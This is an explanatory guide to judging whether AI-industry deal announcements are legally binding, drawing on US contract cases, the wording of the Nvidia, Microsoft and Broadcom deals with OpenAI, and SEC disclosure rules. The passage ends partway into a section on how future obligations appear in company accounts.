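# Telling binding from non-binding claims in AI industry announcements

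## What makes a promise binding

Companies that develop artificial intelligence, and the firms that supply them with chips, power and data centers, regularly announce plans to rent computing capacity, build on a site, or test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Some of these promises are binding, meaning that a court will enforce them or make the company pay for breaking them, while others leave the company free to change its mind. Press releases use much the same verbs for both. Whether a promise is binding does not settle whether the company will keep it, since companies carry out many non-binding plans and some fail to perform binding contracts.

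Meta has made both binding and non-binding promises. In November 2025 Meta (2025) wrote that it was "committing over $600 billion in the US by 2028" to AI technology, infrastructure and workforce expansion. Five months later CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, reported in its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a form that US public companies file soon after certain important events, that Meta had "initially committed to pay" it about $21 billion for cloud capacity. Both statements use the verb "commit", but only the second describes a debt to a particular company. If CoreWeave delivers the capacity and Meta refuses to pay, CoreWeave can sue for the money. The $600 billion pledge named no recipient, set no yearly schedule and attached no penalty. If Meta had spent only $400 billion by the end of 2028, it would be somewhat embarrassed, but no one could sue for the other $200 billion.

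The larger figure also had a casual start. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave it to President Trump at a White House dinner in September 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that an open microphone then caught him apologizing, "I wasn't sure what number you wanted to go with." The remark is some evidence of how firm the number was that night, but much weaker evidence of whether Meta will spend the money. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) described the company as still pushing ahead with the plan.

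### What a contract needs

Contract law in the United States is mostly state law, developed by judges. It requires roughly four things: an agreement, an intent to be bound by it, terms definite enough to apply, and something given in exchange, which lawyers call consideration.

Two companies can settle every detail of a deal and still have no contract, because they must also agree to be bound by it. Pierre Leval, a federal trial judge in New York, explained this in *Teachers Ins. and Annuity Ass'n v. Tribune Co* (1987), and his opinion is still the usual starting point for half-finished deals. Courts look for intent to be bound in what the parties said and did, so a reservation that an executive never voiced does not count.

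A binding promise must be definite enough for a judge to tell whether somebody broke it, and by how much. Meta's order from CoreWeave covers computing capacity up to fixed dates in 2032. Meta's $600 billion pledge covers "AI technology, infrastructure, and workforce expansion", and it is unclear whether an engineer's salary counts toward it. The pledge also lacks consideration, since nobody gave Meta anything in return for it.

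### The papers that come before a contract

Large deals take months, and different specialists negotiate different parts. *Designing and Enforcing Preliminary Agreements*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, describes how parties stop midway to write down what they have agreed so far. These interim papers go by several names:

- A term sheet lists the main commercial points, such as price, quantity and duration.
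- A letter of intent is a signed document saying that the parties plan to make a deal, usually without obliging them to complete it. Nvidia and OpenAI announced one in September 2025.
- A memorandum of understanding records shared aims, and often includes a line denying it any legal force.

The definitive agreement is the final contract. A court can enforce its obligations once its conditions, such as financing or a permit, are met.

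Whether a document is binding depends on its text, and its name is a weak guide. The International Bar Association's *When and how to pull levers* treats letters of intent, agreements in principle and memoranda of understanding alike, as frameworks for further talks, and Leval warned that such labels do not necessarily control the outcome. Term sheets commonly state that they are not binding, according to the law firm Cahill's note *SIGA Technologies, Inc. v. PharmAthene, Inc* (2013). The confidentiality agreement in *Le Norman Operating LLC v. Chalker Energy Partners III* (2017), a dispute over the sale of energy assets, went further. It ruled out any contract "unless and until a definitive agreement has been executed and delivered", and specified that a signed letter of intent would not count as a definitive agreement. Lawyers include such clauses because courts have sometimes found obligations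 in documents whose signers believed they had taken on none.

### Half-finished deals in court

In 1982 the Tribune Company of Chicago was selling the Daily News Building in New York and wanted to borrow $76 million against the deal. Five lenders turned it down. The sixth, the pension insurer Teachers, sent a commitment letter for a 14-year loan at 15.25%. The letter came with a two-page summary of terms, and Tribune's signature would make the two "a binding agreement between us". Tribune's treasurer signed against the advice of its outside lawyer, but added that acceptance was subject to approval by Tribune's board and to satisfactory final documents. Interest rates then fell sharply, and Tribune could borrow for much less. It refused to meet again unless Teachers agreed to a new condition about how the loan would appear in Tribune's accounts, and Teachers sued.

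Leval held that Tribune was bound, and distinguished two sorts of binding preliminary agreement, which later courts named Type I and Type II. In a Type I agreement, the parties have settled everything they think needs settling and only want a more formal document. Either can demand performance immediately. In a Type II agreement, they have settled the major terms, left others open, and committed themselves to negotiate the rest in good faith. Neither can demand the finished deal, and the talks may still fail over an honest disagreement. But neither may renounce the deal, abandon the talks, or insist on conditions that do not fit what they have already agreed. The Tribune letter was Type II. Leval read its reservation about board approval as allowing Tribune to insist on proper documents, but not to drop the loan because a cheaper one had become available.

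Leval did not think courts should often find preliminary agreements binding. Open terms, future approvals and documents still to be drafted raise a "strong presumption" that nobody is bound yet. Teachers overcame that presumption because the letter was full of contract language and Tribune had asked in writing for a "firm commitment". To a lesser degree, it also helped that Teachers had set the money aside and that lenders do treat some such letters as binding. Critics worry that courts will trap companies in contracts they never meant to make, but Leval answered that a company can easily protect itself by not signing anything that contains the words "binding agreement". So when an AI company describes a deal as subject to board approval or final documents, an observer should lean toward reading it as non-binding, though the phrase alone does not settle the question.

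The leading case on what a party owes for breaking a duty to negotiate comes from Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated. In 2006 two small drug developers, SIGA and PharmAthene, were planning to merge. They drew up a term sheet for a license to SIGA's antiviral drug, with the footer "Non Binding Terms". They then signed a loan agreement and a merger agreement, which both required them, if the merger failed, to negotiate a license in good faith "in accordance with the terms" of that sheet. Although the term sheet was labeled non-binding, these contracts gave it legal force.

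The merger did fail. SIGA had won government grants and needed PharmAthene's money less, and it ended the merger agreement once the deadline passed. It then asked for $100 million upfront instead of the $6 million in the term sheet, and $235 million in milestone payments instead of $10 million (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2013). The Delaware Supreme Court called this bad faith. It also kept the rule fairly narrow. A company is liable only if it proposes terms substantially different from the old ones and does so in bad faith, which means conscious wrongdoing, not just poor judgment.

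The parties disputed which of two measures of loss should apply. Reliance damages repay what the injured party spent on the failed deal. Expectation damages give it what it would have gained from the completed deal, including profits, and can be many times larger. The court allowed expectation damages if the trial judge finds that the parties would have reached agreement but for the bad faith, and if the injured party can prove the amount with reasonable certainty. This looked hard to prove for an unfinished drug with no sales, and the trial judge had at first thought a lump sum too speculative. By the time the case returned to the trial judge, SIGA had won a government contract for the drug worth over $460 million. The judge took that into account and awarded $113 million. Crane (2016), in *Delaware Supreme Court Holds That Expectation Damages ... Are Not Too Speculative*, put the total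 at about $194 million with interest and costs. The Supreme Court affirmed, with one of its five judges dissenting on the damages, and held that doubts about the amount should generally count against the party that broke the contract.

Damages for the same conduct can be far lower elsewhere. New York's highest court has limited damages for breaking an agreement to negotiate to the other side's out-of-pocket expenses, known as reliance damages. A New York judge applied that limit in 2015 to a letter of intent for a lease with an Amazon company, so the landlord could not claim lost profits, according to the Commercial Division Blog's *Damages for Breach of "Agreement to Agree" Limited to Out-of-Pocket Expenses* (2015). California courts also award only reliance damages, reasoning that nobody can know what the final terms would have been, as FindLaw's *California Court Morphs Unenforceable "Agreement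 to Agree" into a "Contract to Negotiate an Agreement"* reports. Illinois law may allow lost profits. A company that walks away from a letter of intent in bad faith might therefore owe the other side's legal bills or a nine-figure award, depending on a governing-law clause that press releases seldom mention.

In *Texaco v. Pennzoil*, a press release became evidence of whether the parties to a deal had intended to be bound. In early January 1984, Pennzoil agreed to buy into Getty Oil. A family trust and a museum, which together held just over half of Getty's shares, signed a four-page memorandum of agreement, and on January 3 Getty's board voted 15 to 1 for the deal at $110 a share plus at least $5 later. The press release the next morning described an agreement "in principle", subject to a definitive merger agreement. Texaco then offered the trust $125 a share, and on January 6 Getty's board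 switched to Texaco. Pennzoil sued Texaco for inducing Getty to break a contract. The jury found that Getty, the trust and the museum had intended to bind themselves on January 3, before anyone had signed a final contract. It put Pennzoil's loss at $7.53 billion and added $3 billion in punitive damages.

On appeal Texaco argued that the press release proved there had been no contract. Warren (1987), in *Texaco v. Pennzoil*, went through four factors that New York courts use:

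1. Had either side expressly reserved the right not to be bound before signing? The release was ambiguous. It made the "transaction" subject to a definitive agreement, which is weaker than making the agreement itself conditional, and it described in plain indicative verbs what shareholders "will receive" and what Pennzoil "will contribute". Witnesses disagreed about what business people mean by "agreement in principle".
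2. Had anyone begun to perform? Hardly, though there had been only about 48 hours in which to do it.
3. Had the parties agreed on all the essential terms? The jury had enough evidence to think so.
4. Was the deal so large that one would expect a signed contract first? Yes, and this favored Texaco, but it did not decide the matter.

The appeals court let the jury's finding of a contract stand, but it asked only whether the evidence could support that finding, and a different jury might well have decided otherwise. The damages were against Texaco for interfering with the contract, not against Getty for changing its mind. Either side could probably have prevented the dispute with one clear sentence saying that it would not be bound until signing, since under New York law there is no contract before then if either side has made that known.

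### Promises made to the public

Teachers, PharmAthene and Pennzoil had each bargained with another party. When a company makes a promise to the public, usually nobody has accepted an offer or given anything in exchange, so nobody has a contract to sue on. This is ordinarily true of voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law required the company to make. Most AI safety pledges began as voluntary commitments, although legislatures can give them force by statute.

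Even a real contract usually protects only the parties to it. Meta and CoreWeave can amend theirs whenever both agree, and a town or investor that had counted on the full $21 billion would ordinarily have no right under the contract to object.

Under a narrow exception called promissory estoppel, a court may enforce a promise without any exchange if the company should have expected someone to act on it, that person did act on it, and enforcement is the only way to avoid injustice. The court may also award less than the full value of the promise. The doctrine applies much more readily to a promise made to a particular person than to a headline. For example, Fortune describes graduates of Meta's training academy for data-center trades as having guaranteed positions with contractors. Someone who quit a job to enroll and then got no position might have a claim, depending on what Meta had told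 applicants. Someone who retrained as an electrician after reading about the $600 billion would have almost no claim, because Meta made no specific promise to that person.

A company's partner also cannot use promissory estoppel to improve on a contract it already has. The trial judge in the SIGA case had also found SIGA liable for promissory estoppel, but the Delaware Supreme Court reversed that finding because a fully enforceable contract already contained the promise, according to Justia's *Siga Technologies, Inc. v. Pharmathene, Inc*.

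### Six questions to ask of any promise

Six questions cover most of what makes a promise legally binding, and they apply equally to a chip order and a safety pledge. The answers below for Meta's two promises come from the CoreWeave filing and from Meta itself.

| Question | Order from CoreWeave, March 2026 | US investment pledge, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who promises? | Meta, to pay; CoreWeave, to supply | Meta |
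| To whom? | Each other | No one in particular |
| How much? | About $21 billion, for capacity running into 2032 | Over $600 billion by 2028 |
| On what conditions? | CoreWeave must deliver the capacity and keep it available | None stated |
| With what exit? | Either side may terminate for cause | Meta needs none |
| With what consequence for breach? | A claim for damages, within limits the contract sets | None in contract law |

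"For cause" generally means that the other side has seriously failed to perform, so neither company can leave simply because it has found a better deal. Tribune wanted that freedom but did not have it. The sixth question is often the hardest to answer. CoreWeave published its *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, the contract under which Meta places its orders, but with parts blacked out as confidential. If the second question has no answer for a given promise, the other five matter much less, at least in court.

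### What holds a company to a promise without law

Companies also keep promises that nobody could enforce, partly to protect their reputations. A customer that expects to buy again has reason to pay for the first order. When CoreWeave signed a deal with Meta worth up to $14.2 billion in September 2025, CoreWeave's chief executive told Bloomberg that Meta had liked their previous contracts and "came back for more" (*CoreWeave Inks $14 Billion Meta Deal, Highlighting AI Demand*, 2025). The $21 billion order followed six months later. The pressure to keep a public pledge is more diffuse, although Zuckerberg gave his number to a president in person, which makes it harder to back out quietly.

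Money already spent is probably the stronger force. A half-built data center earns nothing, so each dollar spent on a site makes finishing it more attractive relative to stopping. Meta has raised its plans for one site in Louisiana to more than $50 billion, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*, and has already signed contracts worth more than $1.6 billion with local companies. Those contracts are presumably binding even though the $600 billion plan is not. Plans often become binding this way, one purchase at a time. But $1.6 billion is only about 3% of the site's planned total, and even allowing for contracts with firms from elsewhere, an observer should not treat the rest as binding.

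Dependence on a partner also binds a company to its promises, but unevenly. Microsoft made up 71% of CoreWeave's revenue in one quarter of 2025, according to RCR Wireless' *CoreWeave signs $14.2 billion Meta deal to supply AI compute*. A supplier in that position will go to great lengths to deliver, but it may also accept worse terms from its main customer even when it would have a good case in court. Dependence can also end quickly. SIGA kept to the merger while it was short of cash and left once the grants had arrived. The contracts it had signed in the meantime made leaving expensive.

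## Reading the wording of an announcement

A press release is usually the first public document about a deal and may be the only one for weeks. Its wording is good evidence of whether the companies have signed a contract and of how much of the headline sum (the largest figure in the announcement or the press) depends on later events. It is much weaker evidence of whether they will go through with the deal.

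On September 22, 2025, Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, and OpenAI published a release that contains most of the phrases worth recognizing (Nvidia, 2025). The companies announced "a letter of intent" for a partnership "to deploy at least 10 gigawatts" of Nvidia systems, and said Nvidia "intends to invest up to $100 billion" in OpenAI as those systems go into service. Gigawatts measure electrical power, and RTÉ's *Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI* compared ten of them to the needs of more than eight million US households.

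### Signal words and where they mislead

The type of document is the best single clue. A "letter of intent", "memorandum of understanding" or "term sheet" usually means that no definitive agreement exists yet, though the label can mislead, as it did in the SIGA case. Nvidia and OpenAI did not include their letter of intent in the release, so readers could not check whether it obliged the companies to negotiate in good faith. But readers could see that terms remained open, because the companies wrote that they "look forward to finalizing the details" in "the coming weeks". A sentence like that, often near the end, is better evidence than the label. "Strategic partnership" and "collaboration" don't help, since companies use them for both contracts and plans.

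"Intends to", "plans to" and "expects to" describe a company's intentions, which it can change later without having lied. Companies often use "will" for plans too, although it sounds firmer. In the bullet points at the top of the Nvidia release, the first gigawatt "will be deployed in the second half of 2026". In the paragraph below, the same gigawatt "is targeted to come online" in that period. When a release contains two versions of one claim, the weaker one is safer to rely on. "Will" still has some value, since it helped Pennzoil in the Texaco case.

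"Has agreed to" and "has entered into an agreement to" are stronger, because they report a legal act that has already happened. The reader still has to check what the company agreed to or signed. Nvidia's earnings release of November 19, 2025 listed among the quarter's highlights that the company had announced a partnership with OpenAI to deploy at least 10 gigawatts. The statement was true, but the completed act it reported was the announcement of the partnership.

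The phrases "up to" and "at least" don't show whether a promise is binding. "Up to" sets a maximum, so Nvidia could have invested nothing without contradicting its announcement. "At least" sets a minimum, but in a letter of intent that minimum is only planned. In Meta's $14.2 billion contract with CoreWeave, "up to" meant only that the final bill could be smaller.

Many announcements also tie money to later events. Nvidia would invest "progressively as each gigawatt is deployed", which comes to about $10 billion per gigawatt if it spread the money evenly. The companies gave a target date for only the first of the ten gigawatts, so about a tenth of the headline sum had even a target date when the deal was announced. It also matters who controls the event. A promise that depends on a regulator's approval can still bind the company that made it, but one that depends on signing a further agreement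 usually binds neither side.

Missing details can also suggest that a deal isn't binding. The release included no price for the OpenAI shares or the chips, and no completion date for the whole project. A judge would struggle to enforce a purchase on those terms. But companies often keep prices confidential in binding contracts too, as CoreWeave did when it published its agreement with Meta. So a missing quantity or end date is a somewhat better warning sign than a missing price.

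US law protects companies from some investor lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, provided they identify the forecasts and warn of the risks. Public companies therefore end nearly every release with a notice about forward-looking statements, even when announcing a signed contract, so the notice alone is little evidence that a deal is non-binding. The list of statements it covers is more useful. Nvidia's list began with its "intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI", and then the timeline for deployment. Nvidia also disclaimed any duty to update these statements except where the law requires it, so readers should not expect a second press release if the plan changes.

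### What readers could know on the first day

News coverage dropped most of these qualifications within hours. The Reuters headline, "Nvidia to invest $100 billion in OpenAI", left out both "intends" and "up to". RTÉ kept "up to" but opened its report by saying that Nvidia "will invest" the money. *Nvidia pours $100 billion into OpenAI* (Lichtenberg, 2025) correctly described the letter of intent and the staged payments, but its headline implied that the money was already moving.

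In *NVIDIA (Intends to) Invest (Up to) $100B in OpenAI (Over Time)*, Siegler went through the release phrase by phrase and pointed out that Nvidia might invest less than the full amount, or nothing. Siegler also noted that the companies had not made clear whether Nvidia would receive shares. RTÉ reported some of the missing terms, citing a person close to OpenAI: Nvidia would get non-voting shares, and would pay the first $10 billion only once the companies had a definitive agreement for OpenAI to buy Nvidia's systems.

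A careful reader could therefore have known on September 22 that the companies had not finished their contract, that nothing in the release obliged Nvidia to pay, and that $100 billion was a maximum spread over years. OpenAI also remained free to buy from others, since it had named Nvidia only "a preferred" partner. But the reader had no way to know whether the plan would succeed. Siegler thought it might become one of the biggest business deals ever, and guessed that OpenAI might slow down work on its own chips. That guess held up less well than Siegler's reading of the wording, since three weeks later OpenAI announced 10 gigawatts of its own chips with Broadcom.

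### From $100 billion to $30 billion

Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2025), the quarterly report it filed in November, is more precise than the press release. One paragraph describes three investments in different terms. Nvidia had "committed to invest $5 billion in Intel", subject to regulatory approval. It had "entered into an agreement" to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, subject to closing conditions. With OpenAI it had "entered into a letter of intent with an opportunity to invest", and it gave no amount. Nvidia warned that none of the three investments was certain to close, but it added only for OpenAI that there was "no assurance" of a definitive agreement. When a company describes several deals together, comparing the wording is often the quickest way to rank how binding they are.

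On December 2, ten weeks after the companies had promised details "in the coming weeks", Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors, "We still haven't completed a definitive agreement." Roytburg (2025), in *Nvidia CFO admits the $100 billion OpenAI megadeal ‘still’ isn’t signed*, also reported her more telling statement that the roughly $500 billion of demand Nvidia expected for its two newest chip generations across 2025 and 2026 included nothing from the new agreement. Outsiders should hesitate to include a deal in their forecasts when the company itself has left it out. OpenAI was still using plenty of Nvidia chips, but it got them through cloud companies such as Microsoft and Oracle.

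In late January the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the plan had stalled amid doubts inside Nvidia. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the suggestion that he was unhappy with OpenAI "nonsense". But on February 1, 2026 he told reporters in Taipei that the $100 billion "was never a commitment" (Wu and Lichtenberg, 2026, *Pledge to invest $100 billion in OpenAI was ‘never a commitment’*). He said OpenAI had "invited" Nvidia to invest up to that amount, and Nvidia would go "one step at a time". Asked whether the first gigawatt was on schedule, he answered that it was "up to OpenAI". His account described the legal position fairly and matched the September wording, but it played down what Nvidia had told the public, because a company that says it "intends" to invest has gone further than one that says it was invited to.

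The investment took a different form on February 27, when OpenAI announced a $110 billion funding round that included $30 billion from Nvidia for shares, with no link to how many gigawatts OpenAI deployed. Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026) adds that OpenAI made binding commitments at the same time for computing capacity on Vera Rubin, Nvidia's new chip platform. In March Huang said the full $100 billion was "probably not in the cards", partly because OpenAI was preparing to go public. The round closed on March 31.

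The table applies the six questions from the previous section to Nvidia's investment at each date.

| Question | Sept. 22, 2025: release | Nov. 2025: quarterly report | Dec. 2, 2025: Kress | Feb. 1, 2026: Huang | Feb. 27, 2026: funding round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who promises? | No one; Nvidia states an intention | No one; Nvidia has an "opportunity" | No one | No one; Nvidia had an invitation | Nvidia |
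| To whom? | OpenAI would receive the money | Same | Same | Same | OpenAI |
| How much? | Up to $100 billion | No amount given | Nothing in the sales forecast | Well below $100 billion in the current round | $30 billion |
| On what conditions? | A final contract, then each gigawatt deployed | A definitive agreement | A definitive agreement | A separate decision on each round | Completion of the round, with no deployment targets |
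| With what exit? | Either side can decline to sign | Same | Same | Same | Whatever the share purchase contract allows |
| With what consequence for breach? | None visible; perhaps a claim for bad-faith negotiation | Same | Same | Same | A claim under that contract |

Nvidia's legal position hardly changed between September and early February. The first release had already implied most of what the public heard, more and more bluntly, in the later statements.

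Nvidia ended up investing $30 billion of the announced $100 billion, but this did not necessarily leave OpenAI worse off, at least at first. Under the original plan, Nvidia might have paid only about $10 billion by the end of 2026, even if the first gigawatt was on schedule. OpenAI instead got three times as much within months, and Nvidia could not withhold the money if a data center ran late. OpenAI gave up the prospect of another $70 billion in later years, but it had never had a right to that money.

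### A non-binding memorandum that led to a contract

Eleven days before the Nvidia release, OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft said in a three-sentence joint statement that they had signed "a non-binding memorandum of understanding" and were working to finalize the terms "in a definitive agreement". Quartz reported that the memorandum could allow OpenAI to restructure and eventually go public, and that the companies had disclosed no financial details.

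The Microsoft and OpenAI announcement had weaker wording than the Nvidia release. The two companies called their memorandum non-binding in the first sentence, a word that appears nowhere in the Nvidia release, and they gave no sum, quantity or date. Yet they reached a definitive agreement about seven weeks later, in late October, while the $100 billion Nvidia plan never led to one.

The most likely explanation is that the two plans depended on different things. Microsoft was OpenAI's main backer, the two already had years of contracts between them, and OpenAI wanted to restructure soon. Lawyers could finish most of that work on paper. The Nvidia plan required ten gigawatts of data centers that nobody had yet built and a great deal of money that OpenAI had not yet raised. To predict whether a non-binding plan will become a contract, an observer should look at how badly each side needs it and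 how much has to be built first, though press releases usually give little information about either.

### Two documents in one Broadcom release

Broadcom (2025), which develops custom chips with large AI companies, announced its own 10-gigawatt deal with OpenAI on October 13, 2025. Broadcom wrote in one sentence that the companies had "long-standing agreements on the co-development and supply" of the chips, and in the next that they had "signed a term sheet to deploy racks" containing those chips and Broadcom's networking equipment. The supply agreements are probably contracts, but the term sheet, judging by its name, probably is not. A hurried reader could easily have linked the 10 gigawatts to the wrong document. The companies "targeted" a start in the second half of 2026 and completion by the end of 2029, and gave no price.

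Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, confirmed the distinction two months later, in AlphaStreet's *Broadcom Inc (AVGO) Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). An analyst asked whether the OpenAI deal was non-binding, like OpenAI's arrangements with Nvidia and the chipmaker AMD. Tan did not say yes or no, but called the 10-gigawatt announcement "an agreement to be aligned" on developing that capacity between 2027 and 2029, and did not expect much from it in 2026. He said the chip program was separate and would have "a committed element".

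In the same call, Tan used different language for firm sales. Anthropic had placed a $10 billion order, followed by an $11 billion order for delivery in late 2026. Across all customers, Broadcom had $73 billion of AI orders to deliver over the next 18 months. Tan called these orders and gave amounts and delivery periods. Executives generally say "order" when they have one to report, so "aligned" strongly suggested that Tan had none.

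OpenAI and Broadcom unveiled a chip from the program, named Jalapeño, in June 2026 and planned to begin deploying it by the end of the year with partners such as Microsoft, according to ANI's *OpenAI, Broadcom Launch Jalapeno AI Chip for LLM Inference* (2026). Broadcom was shipping it by early September. The companies have thus followed through, roughly on the timetable of the October 2025 release, but shipping the first chips does not oblige OpenAI to take 10 gigawatts of them.

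The chips also have to be paid for and installed. Millward (2026) reported in *Broadcom Q3 Results* that Broadcom had partnered with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to support more than 20 gigawatts for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. The first $35 billion of that financing was for a one-gigawatt Anthropic project. Tan also wondered whether customers would deploy the chips on time after Broadcom had shipped them. As of September 2026, OpenAI's chip existed and was on its way to data centers, but the full 10 gigawatts still looked like a plan.

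### The case for and against announcing early

Companies have practical reasons to announce a deal before they sign it. Nvidia's quarterly report describes lead times of more than 12 months for some supplies, and calls the expansion of energy capacity "a complex, multi-year process". A parts maker, utility or lender that waits for the definitive agreement may start a year too late, and a public plan could persuade some of them to start sooner. OpenAI had particular reason to reassure lenders. Fortune (2025) reported that it was burning through cash and did not expect to be cash-flow positive until around the end of the decade. Siegler thought that the Nvidia headlines would relieve some of the pressure on OpenAI's fundraising. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, made a similar point from Nvidia's side, saying that the deal would help ensure that OpenAI's planned capacity "gets built".

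Nvidia's report also gives a good reason to doubt this argument. Nvidia warns that announcements by governments and companies that they intend to buy its products "are often non-binding and may not result in committed volumes", which makes demand harder to estimate. If Nvidia cannot safely order parts based on its customers' announcements, a utility should be at least as wary of building a power line based on one.

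Leaving details out of an announcement can also mislead, because people guess. In September 2025, Broadcom disclosed a $10 billion order without naming the customer. Press reports, including IEEE Techblog's *OpenAI and Broadcom in $10B deal to make custom AI chips*, identified the customer as OpenAI. Many readers credited OpenAI with the firm order until December, when Broadcom's CEO, Hock Tan, revealed that Anthropic had placed it.

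Critics object that investors treat plans as if they were orders. Nvidia's shares rose as much as 4.4% on the day of the letter of intent, and shares of Oracle, which was building data centers for OpenAI, rose about 6%. Broadcom's rose as much as 11% on the day of its term sheet. Fortune described the investors buying these shares as betting on hundreds of billions of dollars in new revenue, although the companies had not explained how OpenAI would pay. Analysts estimated that the Nvidia deal could bring in as much as $500 billion, while Nvidia was counting on none of it. Rasgon also worried that such deals are circular, because Nvidia gives OpenAI money that OpenAI then spends on Nvidia's chips, making sales look stronger than outside demand would justify.

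The share prices alone do not prove the critics right. If investors think a deal has an even chance of going ahead, they should bid the shares up by about half of what a signed contract would add. A 4% rise could reflect that discounting, or it could come from people who read only the headline. The headlines are better evidence of confusion, since several dropped qualifications that were in the release.

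Companies could make a deal's status plain and still keep most of the benefits of announcing it early. Microsoft and OpenAI did this with one word in the first sentence of their announcement. In August 2026, Nvidia announced plans with six financial firms to raise "over $500 billion" of outside money for AI infrastructure, and the same sentence ended with "over time, subject to definitive agreements". A headline may still omit those words, but anyone who reads the whole sentence will know that the firms have not yet committed the money.

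## What securities law makes companies disclose

Companies whose shares trade publicly in the United States have less freedom in what they file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the country's securities regulator, than in what they say in press releases. SEC rules specify which contracts a company must report, how quickly, and when it must publish the contract's text. The heading of a report can help a reader judge whether a contract exists, because some headings are good evidence of one and others are hardly any evidence.

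### Form 8-K and its item numbers

A company that files a Form 8-K must state which numbered item it is reporting under. News stories that cite "a regulatory filing" tend to omit the number, although it is often the most useful information in the document.

Item 1.01 covers a company's entry into a "material definitive agreement" outside the ordinary course of its business. Mayer Brown's guide *What's the Deal?* (2022) defines this as an agreement that creates material obligations enforceable against the company, or material rights that the company can enforce. "Material" roughly means important to a reasonable investor. Non-binding term sheets and letters of intent do not count. In 2002, the SEC proposed requiring companies to report letters of intent too, but it left them out of the final rule in 2004 after companies objected.

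If Nvidia's September 2025 letter of intent with OpenAI was wholly non-binding, Nvidia had no duty to report it under Item 1.01 of Form 8-K. But a letter that created a binding duty to negotiate, like the one Tribune signed with Teachers, could require a report if that duty was material to the company.

The form's definition also includes agreements "whether or not subject to conditions". An Item 1.01 report is therefore strong evidence that a contract exists but much weaker evidence that money will change hands. The company must give the date, the parties and a brief description of the main terms, which is where readers can look for financing conditions or permits. Companies cannot avoid this requirement by signing through a subsidiary, because SEC (2017) staff guidance treats a subsidiary's agreement as reportable if it is material to the parent.

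The company has four business days after signing to file a report. For a contract signed on Monday, September 22, 2025, the deadline would have been Friday, September 26. The Reynolds Center for Business Journalism's *Business Beats Basics* (2024) warns that companies sometimes miss the deadline or file at the last minute. The consequences are also fairly mild, since under SEC rules a failure to file under Item 1.01 is not by itself securities fraud. If a week passes with no report, a material contract is less likely but still possible.

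Item 1.02 covers the end of a material definitive agreement. Weil's *Common 8-K Triggering Events* (2025) notes an exception for contracts that expire on schedule or that both sides fulfill. Otherwise, the company must explain the circumstances and disclose any material penalty for leaving early. It does not have to report talks about ending the contract. It also does not have to report a termination if it believes in good faith that the contract is still in force, unless it has received a formal notice of termination. A troubled deal can therefore go on for months without a report under Item 1.02. A plan that never became a contract, like Nvidia's $100 billion investment, can end without one because there is no agreement to terminate.

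A company can attach a press release about a letter of intent to a Form 8-K under Item 7.01 or 8.01, so a document on the SEC's website under either item doesn't prove that a contract exists. Item 7.01 exists for Regulation FD, the SEC's fair-disclosure rule, which stops companies from giving important news to favored analysts or shareholders before everyone else. WilmerHale's *Keeping Current with Form 8-K* (2024) explains that a company planning to reveal such news in a private meeting must publish it by the time the meeting happens, and one that reveals it by accident must publish it promptly. Item 8.01 covers anything else the company thinks its shareholders would want to know.

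However, a filing under either item does not show that a deal is non-binding. A company that regards a large sale as ordinary business does not have to report it under Item 1.01, but may still use Item 8.01 to tell investors about it. The observer then has to rely on the wording.

### When a company must publish the contract itself

An 8-K summarizes a contract, and the company chooses what to include. Mayer Brown notes that the SEC encourages companies to attach the agreement but does not require it. A separate rule, Item 601(b)(10) of Regulation S-K (*17 CFR § 229.601*, 2023), requires a company to file every material contract made outside the ordinary course of business. The company must file it as an exhibit to the quarterly report (Form 10-Q) or annual report (Form 10-K) for the period in which the contract was signed or took effect. A contract signed in early April may therefore not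 be public until August.

The ordinary-course exemption is large. If a contract "ordinarily accompanies the kind of business" the company does, the company need not file it, however big it is, unless it falls into one of four categories. One covers contracts with insiders such as directors. The other three matter for AI deals:

- A contract on which the business is "substantially dependent", such as one to sell the major part of its products or to buy the major part of the materials or services it needs.
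- A purchase or sale of property, plant or equipment for more than 15% of the company's fixed assets.
- A material lease of property that the company describes in its report.

The same categories determine what counts as ordinary for Item 1.01. Renting out computing capacity is CoreWeave's ordinary business, so by default it would not have to disclose its customer contracts. But Microsoft supplied 71% of CoreWeave's revenue in one quarter of 2025, and the exemption does not cover a contract with a customer that buys the major part of what a company sells. Microsoft would probably not have to file the same contract, because buying capacity from CoreWeave is a small part of its business.

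Whether a contract meets the 15% test also depends on the size of the company's fixed assets. A company with $40 billion of fixed assets that orders $7 billion of chips and servers for its own data centers would normally have to file the contract, because the order equals 17.5% of those assets. For a company with $200 billion of fixed assets, the same order is 3.5%, and this category would not require filing. The biggest buyers do most of the AI spending but can publish the fewest contracts, which makes that spending harder to track.

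A company may redact contract terms that are not material, provided it "customarily and actually" keeps them private. It must mark each gap with brackets and put a notice on the first page. Until 2020 a company also had to believe that publishing the terms would probably cause it competitive harm, but the SEC dropped that requirement (Troutman Pepper, *SEC Eliminates “Competitive Harm” Requirement for Confidential Treatment of Material Contracts*, 2020). Companies do not need permission in advance, but the SEC's staff can ask for the full text afterward. The law firm Skadden (2024) expects the staff to question whether the missing terms are material and whether the company really treats them as confidential. If the company cannot justify a redaction, the staff can make it refile the contract with the term restored.

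A company that blacks out the termination fee in a multibillion-dollar contract is asserting that investors do not need to know it. That assertion may be reasonable if the fee is small, but an observer can't safely assume so, because SEC staff do not check every exhibit.

Companies may also leave out entire attached schedules if they contain nothing material to investors, as long as the company lists what it left out. In cloud contracts, a master agreement often sets the general rules, while separate order forms set the quantities and prices. A reader who finds only the master agreement may learn how a customer can end the contract but not how much it has bought.

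### Future obligations in the accounts

Even when nobody publishes the contract, its effects usually show up in the accounts. The figures there are totals, so readers can seldom pick out a single deal, but they follow stricter definitions than the figures in an announcement.

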